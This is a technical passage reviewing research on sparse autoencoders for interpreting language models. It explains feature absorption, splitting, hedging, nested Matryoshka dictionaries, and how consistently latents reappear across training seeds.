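Sometimes several narrower latents replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an early example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose smaller SAE had a latent for base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. A larger SAE instead had one latent for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

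In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, one SAE has a latent that activates on words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

Composition merges features that can each occur without the other, as in a latent for blue squares, since not everything blue is a square. In absorption, one feature implies the other, as the word "short" always starts with S.

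These differences matter to anyone looking for the general feature:

| | Latents in the dictionary | How to detect the general feature |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | letters, digits and encoded text in base64 | check whether any of the three is active |
| Absorption | "starts with S", "short" | the obvious latent works, with unlisted exceptions |
| Composition | blue square, blue circle, blue triangle | check every combination that includes blue |

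Absorption is the easiest to miss, because the researcher finds a latent that looks right and has no reason to keep searching.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let $a_S$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $a_{\text{short}}$ the direction for whatever is specific to "short". Suppose both have length 1, are perpendicular, and are present at strength 1. The word "short" then gives $a_S + a_{\text{short}}$, and other words starting with S give $a_S$ (ignoring their own specific features). Two dictionaries reconstruct all of these perfectly:

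| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $a_S$ and $a_{\text{short}}$ | $a_S$ and $(a_S + a_{\text{short}})/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active latents on other S words | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption reduces both the number of active latents and the L1 penalty without increasing reconstruction error. An SAE's encoder can easily produce it. For example, if the "starts with S" latent takes the dot product of the activation with $a_S - a_{\text{short}}$, the result is 0 on "short" and 1 on other S words.

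This works only because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the specific feature could also occur alone, the absorbing dictionary would leave at least half of the feature's squared length in the reconstruction error.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a gradual version of this result. As the specific latent absorbs a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction, reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty falls steadily. Their proof lets the absorbing latent's decoder direction grow longer, which exaggerates the drop in the penalty. If that length is fixed at 1, the total activation on "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

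They also trained SAEs on artificial activations with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, absorption occurred between those two but did not affect the other two.

Absorption was partial when the data was less tidy. In one case, the general feature varied in strength. When the specific feature was also present, the general feature's latent was only weakly active (0.22) with the general feature at full strength, and inactive once that strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, also absorbed features, because using one fewer latent on an input lets it use another to reconstruct something else.

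### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because it is a general feature with a known right answer for every input. Their prompts give a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", for which the model should answer "D".

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B and its Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, the experiments compared a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the activation directly, with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No SAE's latents performed as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they caught more words but gave more false positives.

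The "short" example comes from layer 3, in an SAE with an L0 of 59. The SAE's "starts with S" latent has an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). This latent does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. The latent for "short" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. However, it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

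Chanin and colleagues checked that this direction affects the model's answer. Deleting the "short" latent had a much larger effect than deleting any other latent. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, deleting the rest of it had no significant effect.

They then defined an absorption rate as the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right. A word counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its letter are inactive, the probe still gets it right, and one other latent, whose direction partly aligns with the probe's, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The rate rose with the SAE's width and sparsity, and it varied widely between letters. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

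The metric probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores words on which the main latent is weakly active or several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer. But first letters could be an extreme case. Every word has one, so almost any latent for a specific word could absorb it, and a feature with fewer specific versions might be absorbed less.

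Widening an SAE can therefore cause problems that the reconstruction error doesn't measure. The new latents may cover features that the dictionary lacked, but they can also make general latents that used to work fail on some inputs.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composed latents with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. If a large SAE has a "blue square" latent, the meta-SAE should reconstruct that latent's direction as a sum of "blue" and "square".

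"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the latent directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE used about four meta-latents to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

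To test whether such lists are informative, the researchers showed a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

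Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often not atomic. Their evidence supports this well as a claim about latents. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than chance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

The model may still have a separate feature for Einstein, since part of the other 45% of the variance could be specific to him. Only the capital E in his list would distinguish him from Max Planck. The multiple-choice test can't settle this, because the wrong answers were random latents, and a list that merely fit the right topic would rule out most of them.

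Absorption would produce the same kind of list. The "short" latent contains the "starts with S" direction, so a meta-SAE should find "starts with S" inside it even if the model also has a feature for "short". The capital E in the list for Einstein and "words starting with R" in the list for rugby look like examples of absorption.

A third possibility is that the model gives related features overlapping directions. If an atomic Einstein feature had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with each of four perpendicular directions, those four would explain 55% of it. A meta-SAE would then break the feature down even though it isn't a combination of other features.

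Researchers could try to tell these apart with an experiment like the one on "short". They could subtract the meta-latents' contribution from the Einstein direction and measure whether the remainder still affects the model's output about Einstein. If it doesn't, the latent is probably a true composition.

### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell explains both splitting and absorption with one condition, that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another latent is. This condition assumes the same idealised loss and encoder as the result on unlimited width.

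For two latents, the condition comes down to a simple inequality. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions and $\mu$ the second latent's average activation over all inputs. Among the inputs where the first latent is off, let $m$ and $M$ be the second latent's smallest and largest activation. Then

$$1 - \frac{M}{\mu} \;\le\; \cos\theta \;\le\; 1 - \frac{m}{\mu}$$

and the same must hold with the latents swapped. Suppose the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so $m = M = 0$ and $\cos\theta$ must equal 1. The two latents would need the same direction, so a dictionary with distinct latents for dogs and labradors can't be optimal.

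The reason is the same as in the "short" example. Because "dog" is always active when "labrador" is, the SAE can lower the activation of "dog" a little on those inputs and tilt the "labrador" direction towards "dog" to compensate. If "labrador" were sometimes active without "dog", the same change would require a negative activation for "dog", and latent activations can't be negative.

Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. The breeds exclude one another, so when "poodle" is off, "labrador" can be anything from zero to its full strength. If "labrador" has strength 1 and is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the lower limit on $\cos\theta$ is $1 - 1/p$, which is $-1$ or less when $p$ is at most one half. The latents can then coexist at any angle.

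Absorption produces the same arrangement by narrowing the "dog" latent to "dog, but not a labrador". In that sense, it is a form of splitting in which one of the narrower latents covers the leftover cases but still looks like the general latent.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using the 3,700 latents that were active often enough to check. None of their 14 million pairs violated it, as long as the text came from the SAE's training distribution. English has many categories and subcategories, so this is fairly good evidence that training removes strict hierarchies. But the test is lenient, because $\mu$ is tiny for a rare latent, and the pair passes if that latent activates moderately strongly just once while the other is off. Many near-hierarchies could therefore remain.

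A missing hierarchy in the dictionary is therefore no evidence that the model lacks one. Even if the model had a "dog" feature, training would favour a dictionary with latents for labradors and poodles and none for dogs. Other methods can provide evidence about whether the model has the general category, as the probes did for first letters.

A second condition covers features that the dictionary leaves in the reconstruction error. Let $u$ be the direction of a missing feature, with mean strength $\bar{s}$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over all inputs. On inputs where a given latent is off, let its strength range from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$. If the latent's direction is $d$ and the L1 penalty has weight $2\lambda$, then

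$$\frac{\lambda(\bar{s} - s_{\max})}{\sigma^2} \;\le\; d \cdot u \;\le\; \frac{\lambda(\bar{s} - s_{\min})}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and a missing feature is present on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1. If the feature occurs independently of the latent, $d \cdot u$ can be anything up to 0.10. A latent perpendicular to the feature can then be optimal, so the dictionary can omit the feature without damaging the latent. If the feature occurs only when the latent is active, both limits on $d \cdot u$ equal 0.10, so a perpendicular latent can't be optimal. For example, a dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent has to mix some of the labrador direction into "dog".

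### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this mixing directly in *Feature Hedging*. Mixing occurs when an SAE has too few latents for all the features and the features are correlated, so an incomplete dictionary can also distort the features it does contain.

Their simplest case is an SAE with a single latent. Suppose a general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. If the latent points along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.10. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards the specific feature, the error drops to 0.07. The tilt adds a small error when the general feature occurs alone, but it lets the latent capture part of the specific feature when both occur. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because tilting doesn't make the latent active more often.

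Latents can mix features even without a strict hierarchy between them. When only one of two features had a latent and the two tended not to occur together, that latent included a negative amount of the other feature. When the features were positively correlated, it included a positive amount unless the L1 penalty was high. The latent included none of the other feature only when the two were independent, although the decoder's bias still included some of that feature. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned correlated features correctly.

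Absorption and hedging pull in opposite directions:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Does the specific feature have a latent? | yes | no |
| Effect on the general latent's encoder | subtracts the specific feature | adds some of it |
| Worse when the SAE is | wider | narrower |

A researcher who makes an SAE narrower to avoid absorption will therefore get more hedging.

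To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained for another 250 million. For comparison, they gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how much further the old latents' decoder directions moved along the new latents' directions than would be expected for random directions.

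On Gemma 2 2B, hedging by this measure was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones. It fell with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest tested. In one example, the new latent was active on CSS files linked from web pages, and the old latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

The measure may also count some splitting. If a new latent takes over the digits in base64 text, the old "base64" latent covers only the rest, so its direction moves away from the new latent's. The trend with width is still the one expected from hedging.

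### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with artificial activations in which an average of two out of five features were present. They started an SAE from the correct dictionary and allowed it 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and each latent took in part of a correlated feature, with a positive sign if the two features tended to occur together and a negative sign if they tended not to.

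A larger test used 50 features, with about 11 present at a time. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88 under the same limit. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that whenever L0 is below the true number of features present, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

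An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. Starting too high is also easier to correct. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training found the right features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

With a real model, nobody knows the true number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

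$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

where $M$ is the number of latents. Latents that each contain bits of the same features should be more similar to one another, so a good L0 should make this number small. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 it picked out coincided with the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents classify text. Based on this, they conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

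That conclusion is plausible and fits the earlier finding that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises. But a whole model may not have a single correct L0. In the first-letter experiments, the best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters like Z did best at the lowest L0. The main artificial tests also used perpendicular features. If related features in a real model overlap, the dictionary with the least similar latents isn't necessarily the most accurate.

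### Nested dictionaries and matching pursuit

The best-studied remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Its nested dictionaries share one ordered list of latents. The first might contain latents 1 to 128, the next latents 1 to 512, and so on, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The loss is a sum over these sizes:

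$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, and the weights $\beta_m$ are all 1 in the standard version.

Nesting discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing there, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. With an L1 penalty of weight 0.1, absorption reduces the penalty by 0.1 in the small dictionary and about 0.06 in the large one, far too little to offset the added error.

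The protection applies only between latents in different levels. If two latents first appear in the same level, no dictionary contains one without the other. In an SAE with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, three quarters of the latents first appear in the last level, so they have no protection from one another. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the dictionary sizes at random for each batch, which should separate most pairs in at least some batches.

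The main drawback is hedging, which occurs because the inner dictionaries are very narrow SAEs. Hedging adds the specific feature to the general latent and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner levels less weight. With one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave a nearly perfect dictionary. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

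The researchers tested the same idea on Gemma 2 2B, with ten SAEs for each setting. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level kept absorption low and beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing and a measure of splitting. It also beat them on a test of whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others. Higher weights did better on a second test of how well latents separate concepts, and the researchers can't fully explain the discrepancy.

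*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to do best or nearly best on such benchmarks, and that their scores hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows. It also reports that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations poorly in *SynthSAEBench*, so they are a better choice for finding a general feature than for replacing a model's activations.

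In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) change the encoder instead. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. Later choices can therefore depend on earlier ones, whereas an ordinary encoder computes all its dot products at once. The drawback is that matching pursuit must search the dictionary separately for every active latent.

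Matching pursuit doesn't by itself remove the incentive for absorption. On "short", the separate dictionary needs two steps, while the absorbing one needs one, because its combined latent has the larger dot product with the activation (1.41 against 1). If the number of steps is limited, the absorbing dictionary has a step left for something else. The *SynthSAEBench* results for matching pursuit also suggest that a better encoder can make the copy more accurate without making the dictionary match the model's features more closely.

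## Whether two training runs find the same features

Two SAEs trained on the same model and data with the same settings can learn different latents if their initial weights come from different random seeds. Estimates of how many differ range from less than a tenth of the latents to nearly all of them, partly because researchers count matches in different ways.

### Matching latents across runs

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 of one SAE has no reason to resemble latent 12 of another. To compare two runs, researchers need a measure of how similar two latents are and a rule for pairing them off. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out three measures:

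- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two decoder directions.
- Co-activation is high when two latents are active on the same tokens in similar proportions. If $f_j$ and $f_k$ are their activations, it is $\rho_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[f_j f_k] / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}$.
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when researchers delete each latent's contribution.

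Researchers can pair latents one-to-one, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises total similarity, or many-to-one, by matching each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. The choice seems to matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same set of matched latents with both methods.

Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since the nearest neighbour among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. Studies differ in how they compute the similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the cosine, so two latents that push the model in opposite directions count as a match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse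 Autoencoders* keeps the sign and measures angles in the activations' original units. The units matter because rescaling some coordinates more than others can change the angles. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first coordinate by ten raises their cosine to 0.98.

A bigger problem is that the three measures can disagree even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose every activation is $x = z g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and the strength $z$ varies. One latent is active for strengths up to 2, another is active for strengths above 2, and both have the direction $g$. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly, but their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Suppose instead that $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular, and that one latent adds $z g_1$ and another adds $z g_2$. Reconstruction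 is again exact, but co-activation is 1 and decoder similarity is 0. Suvorikova and colleagues use these two cases to prove that decoder similarity and co-activation don't constrain each other.

Their proof concerns pairs of latents, but whole dictionaries can disagree in the same way. In the second case, another SAE could use the directions $\tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 + g_2) \pm \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} w$, where $w$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to both $g_1$ and $g_2$. These directions also have length 1 and add up to $g_1 + g_2$. The two SAEs then have the same activations and the same reconstruction on every input, so all their latents match by co-activation. None match by decoder similarity, because no latent in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other.

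If everything after the SAE's layer were linear, the causal similarity between two features would equal their co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. So perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the later layers remove the component those directions share.

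The two measures also give different results for trained SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. With a cutoff of 0.7, pairs of these SAEs shared 1% of their latents by decoder similarity and about 30% by co-activation. But the cutoff isn't equally strict for both measures. Each SAE uses 16 of its 64 latents on every token, so a latent is active a quarter of the time on average. Two unrelated latents that are each active that often, at a fixed strength, already have a co-activation of 0.25.

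Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested causal similarity directly, using SAEs on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired latents by decoder direction, deleted a latent, separately deleted its partner in another run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

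A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, or when the second SAE's decoder directions stayed random throughout training. Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder weights from one latent to another. Every pair then failed, even though its decoder similarity was exactly 1.

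A decoder similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for deciding whether two latents are interchangeable in an experiment that deletes them. At the SAE's layer, the same kind of error equals $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ the co-activation and $r$ the ratio of the two latents' overall strengths. With $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens. When Li fitted cutoffs for predicting a pass from the latents' directions, the decoder cutoff was 0.96. So many latents that count as shared in the studies below would probably not be interchangeable in such an experiment.

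### Two estimates, 30% and 75%

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted latents as shared only if both their encoders and decoders matched, the same strict test that Ghosh and colleagues later applied to different amounts of data. The runs shared 30% of their latents for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M.

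Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents must be far more likely to recur than others.

The latents without a counterpart, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, tend to be harder to explain, but many are interpretable. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 on a test of how well it predicts the latent's activity, compared with an average of 0.72. Its closest match in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on fragments of words, often in non-English text.

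Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream to measure how reliably each latent reappears across runs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent, they computed the share of other runs that had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This share averaged about 0.75. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. One of their tables lists 52% of latents as stable and 10% as unstable, while another lists 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setting. Most latents are therefore either stable or unstable in both tables, but 38% fall in between in the first and 47% in the second.

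An average reappearance of 0.75 means that two runs picked at random share about 75% of their latents, so it is directly comparable to the 30% for Llama. Both groups tested Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, which allows a closer comparison. At layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. By the definitions of those terms, the average reappearance must be between 56% and 89%, compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The results therefore differ by at least 14 points, even with the same number of latents and nearly the same model (one group used the version of Pythia trained on deduplicated text).

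The matching rule could explain this remainder, because Gerasimov and colleagues don't require encoders to agree. It may not explain all of it, since Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. The groups also trained on different parts of the network, one on MLP outputs and the other on the residual stream. Training length is an unlikely cause, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues on 1 billion, and both groups found that longer training makes runs agree more.

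The effect of width is surprisingly inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose found that runs on Pythia agreed less as they added latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the following shares of unstable latents:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
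| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Gemma 2 2B is the largest model in the table and has the fewest unstable latents, so model size alone doesn't explain the low figure for Llama. But no SAE in the table is as wide as those on Llama, and the jump for Pythia suggests that extrapolating to 131,000 latents would be unwise.

The type of SAE matters too. These are all for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents:

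| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, and that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents are active. This helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common. The ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, so there seems to be a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off isn't fixed, however, because JumpReLU explained as much variance as the best TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents.

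Longer training reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### What the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents matter by setting the activations of random groups of latents to zero and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. They also put the resulting reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured the next-token loss. Because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the variance explained and raised the loss only modestly, while removing the much smaller number of stable latents did much more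 damage.

Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Automatic explanations of unstable latents mostly concern spelling, such as words starting with "Tor" or containing "wr". Explanations of stable latents more often concern phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100.

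The masking test shows that the average unstable latent contributes little on average text. It can't rule out that unstable latents matter for rare behaviours, because those behaviours barely affect the average loss. Suvorikova and colleagues also give a reason not to dismiss unstable latents.

They measured where two dictionaries disagree without sorting latents into matched and unmatched. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$. The method, called optimal transport, looks for the cheapest way to turn one dictionary's weights into the other's. Moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs $c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk})$ per unit, so it is free if the two are always active together in the same proportion and costs 2 if they never are. If $P_{jk}$ is the amount moved, the total disagreement is

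$$D = \sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk}$$

This allows partial matches. For example, two of the TinyStories SAEs each had a latent for words like "mom" and "dad". Nearly 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but that made up only 55% of the second's weight.

Suvorikova and colleagues then took 30 SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M and sorted their latents by energy. The latents holding the bottom 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, depending on the model and width, while those holding the top 50% accounted for only 16% to 29%.

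This agrees with the masking test in one respect, since low-energy latents account for the most disagreement relative to their weight. But seed dependence also affects latents that researchers would want to study. The top half of the energy belongs to only 2 to 16 latents per SAE, which are active in most documents, often on punctuation and function words. The rest of the dictionary contains nearly every latent that a researcher would want to name, and it accounts for 71% to 84% of the disagreement.

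These percentages are rough. Suvorikova and colleagues report them without confidence intervals, and their method includes a penalty that spreads each latent's weight over several partners, so even an SAE compared with itself gets a positive cost. When the Pythia SAEs were compared with themselves, less than 30% of the weight stayed with the identical latent. Training also used only 24,576 short stories, and the results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained on so little text would still change a lot with more.

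Because co-activation depends on the text, agreement between two fixed SAEs can change with the topic. On TinyStories-1M, all 190 pairs from 20 SAEs disagreed more on stories about family than on stories about animals, but the difference was only about 2.6% of the total cost. In the original five SAEs, nearly two thirds of the difference arose because different latents carried the energy, and the rest because latents were active together to a different degree. Suvorikova and colleagues couldn't distinguish the difference from zero on the three larger models, using ten seeds for each.

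### Different directions in the same region

Two SAEs can disagree about every latent and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose four latents in one SAE point along four perpendicular axes, and four latents in another point along

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent has a match at 0.7, yet both sets span the same four dimensions. If most inputs lay along just one of the axes, sparsity would favour the first set, which needs only one active latent where the second needs four. When neither set is much sparser than the other, training can produce either set.

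Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the instability in real SAEs is of this kind. They measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions occupies with its effective rank,

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions. Directions spread evenly over $n$ dimensions have an effective rank of $n$. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. The main dimensions that unstable latents occupied in one run also captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the same run.

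This is weak evidence on its own, because 450 dimensions is more than half of the space, so two runs would almost inevitably overlap there. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions alone. It worked nearly as well on a new run as on the one it was trained on, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7. A classifier that labelled every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. So unstable latents occur in a recognisable region, even though their exact directions change between runs.

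Two training runs can find different features even when the data has a definite set of true features. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this in a simulation, building 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions and twenty lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the twenty reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly.

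The researchers could still recover some information about the twenty features. They took inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, subtracted the other latents' contributions, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's latents were. The procedure relied on knowing the number of features, and retraining the encoder around the recovered directions didn't improve reconstruction, so it is not yet a method for real models.

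### Does unstable mean unreal?

A latent that disappears when the seed changes may still correspond to a feature of the model. The second SAE may not have had room for the feature, training may not have found it, or the matching rule may have missed it.

An SAE with too few latents has to leave features out, and which ones may depend on the seed. Suppose a model has 20,000 rare features of equal value and an SAE has 1,000 latents for them. Each run would pick up a different 5%, and those latents would all count as unstable even though the features they found were real. If this were the main cause of instability, wider SAEs should have fewer unstable latents. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents does lower the unstable share at layer 4, from 22% to 9% in GPT-2 and from 14% to 5% in Pythia. But it raises the share from 3% to 4% at layer 10 of GPT-2 and from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia, although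 that 47% might include many latents that barely trained.

The simulation with the plane is a counterexample to the second premise, because training failed to find definite features that were present. The two dictionaries with identical activations but different directions are a counterexample to the third premise.

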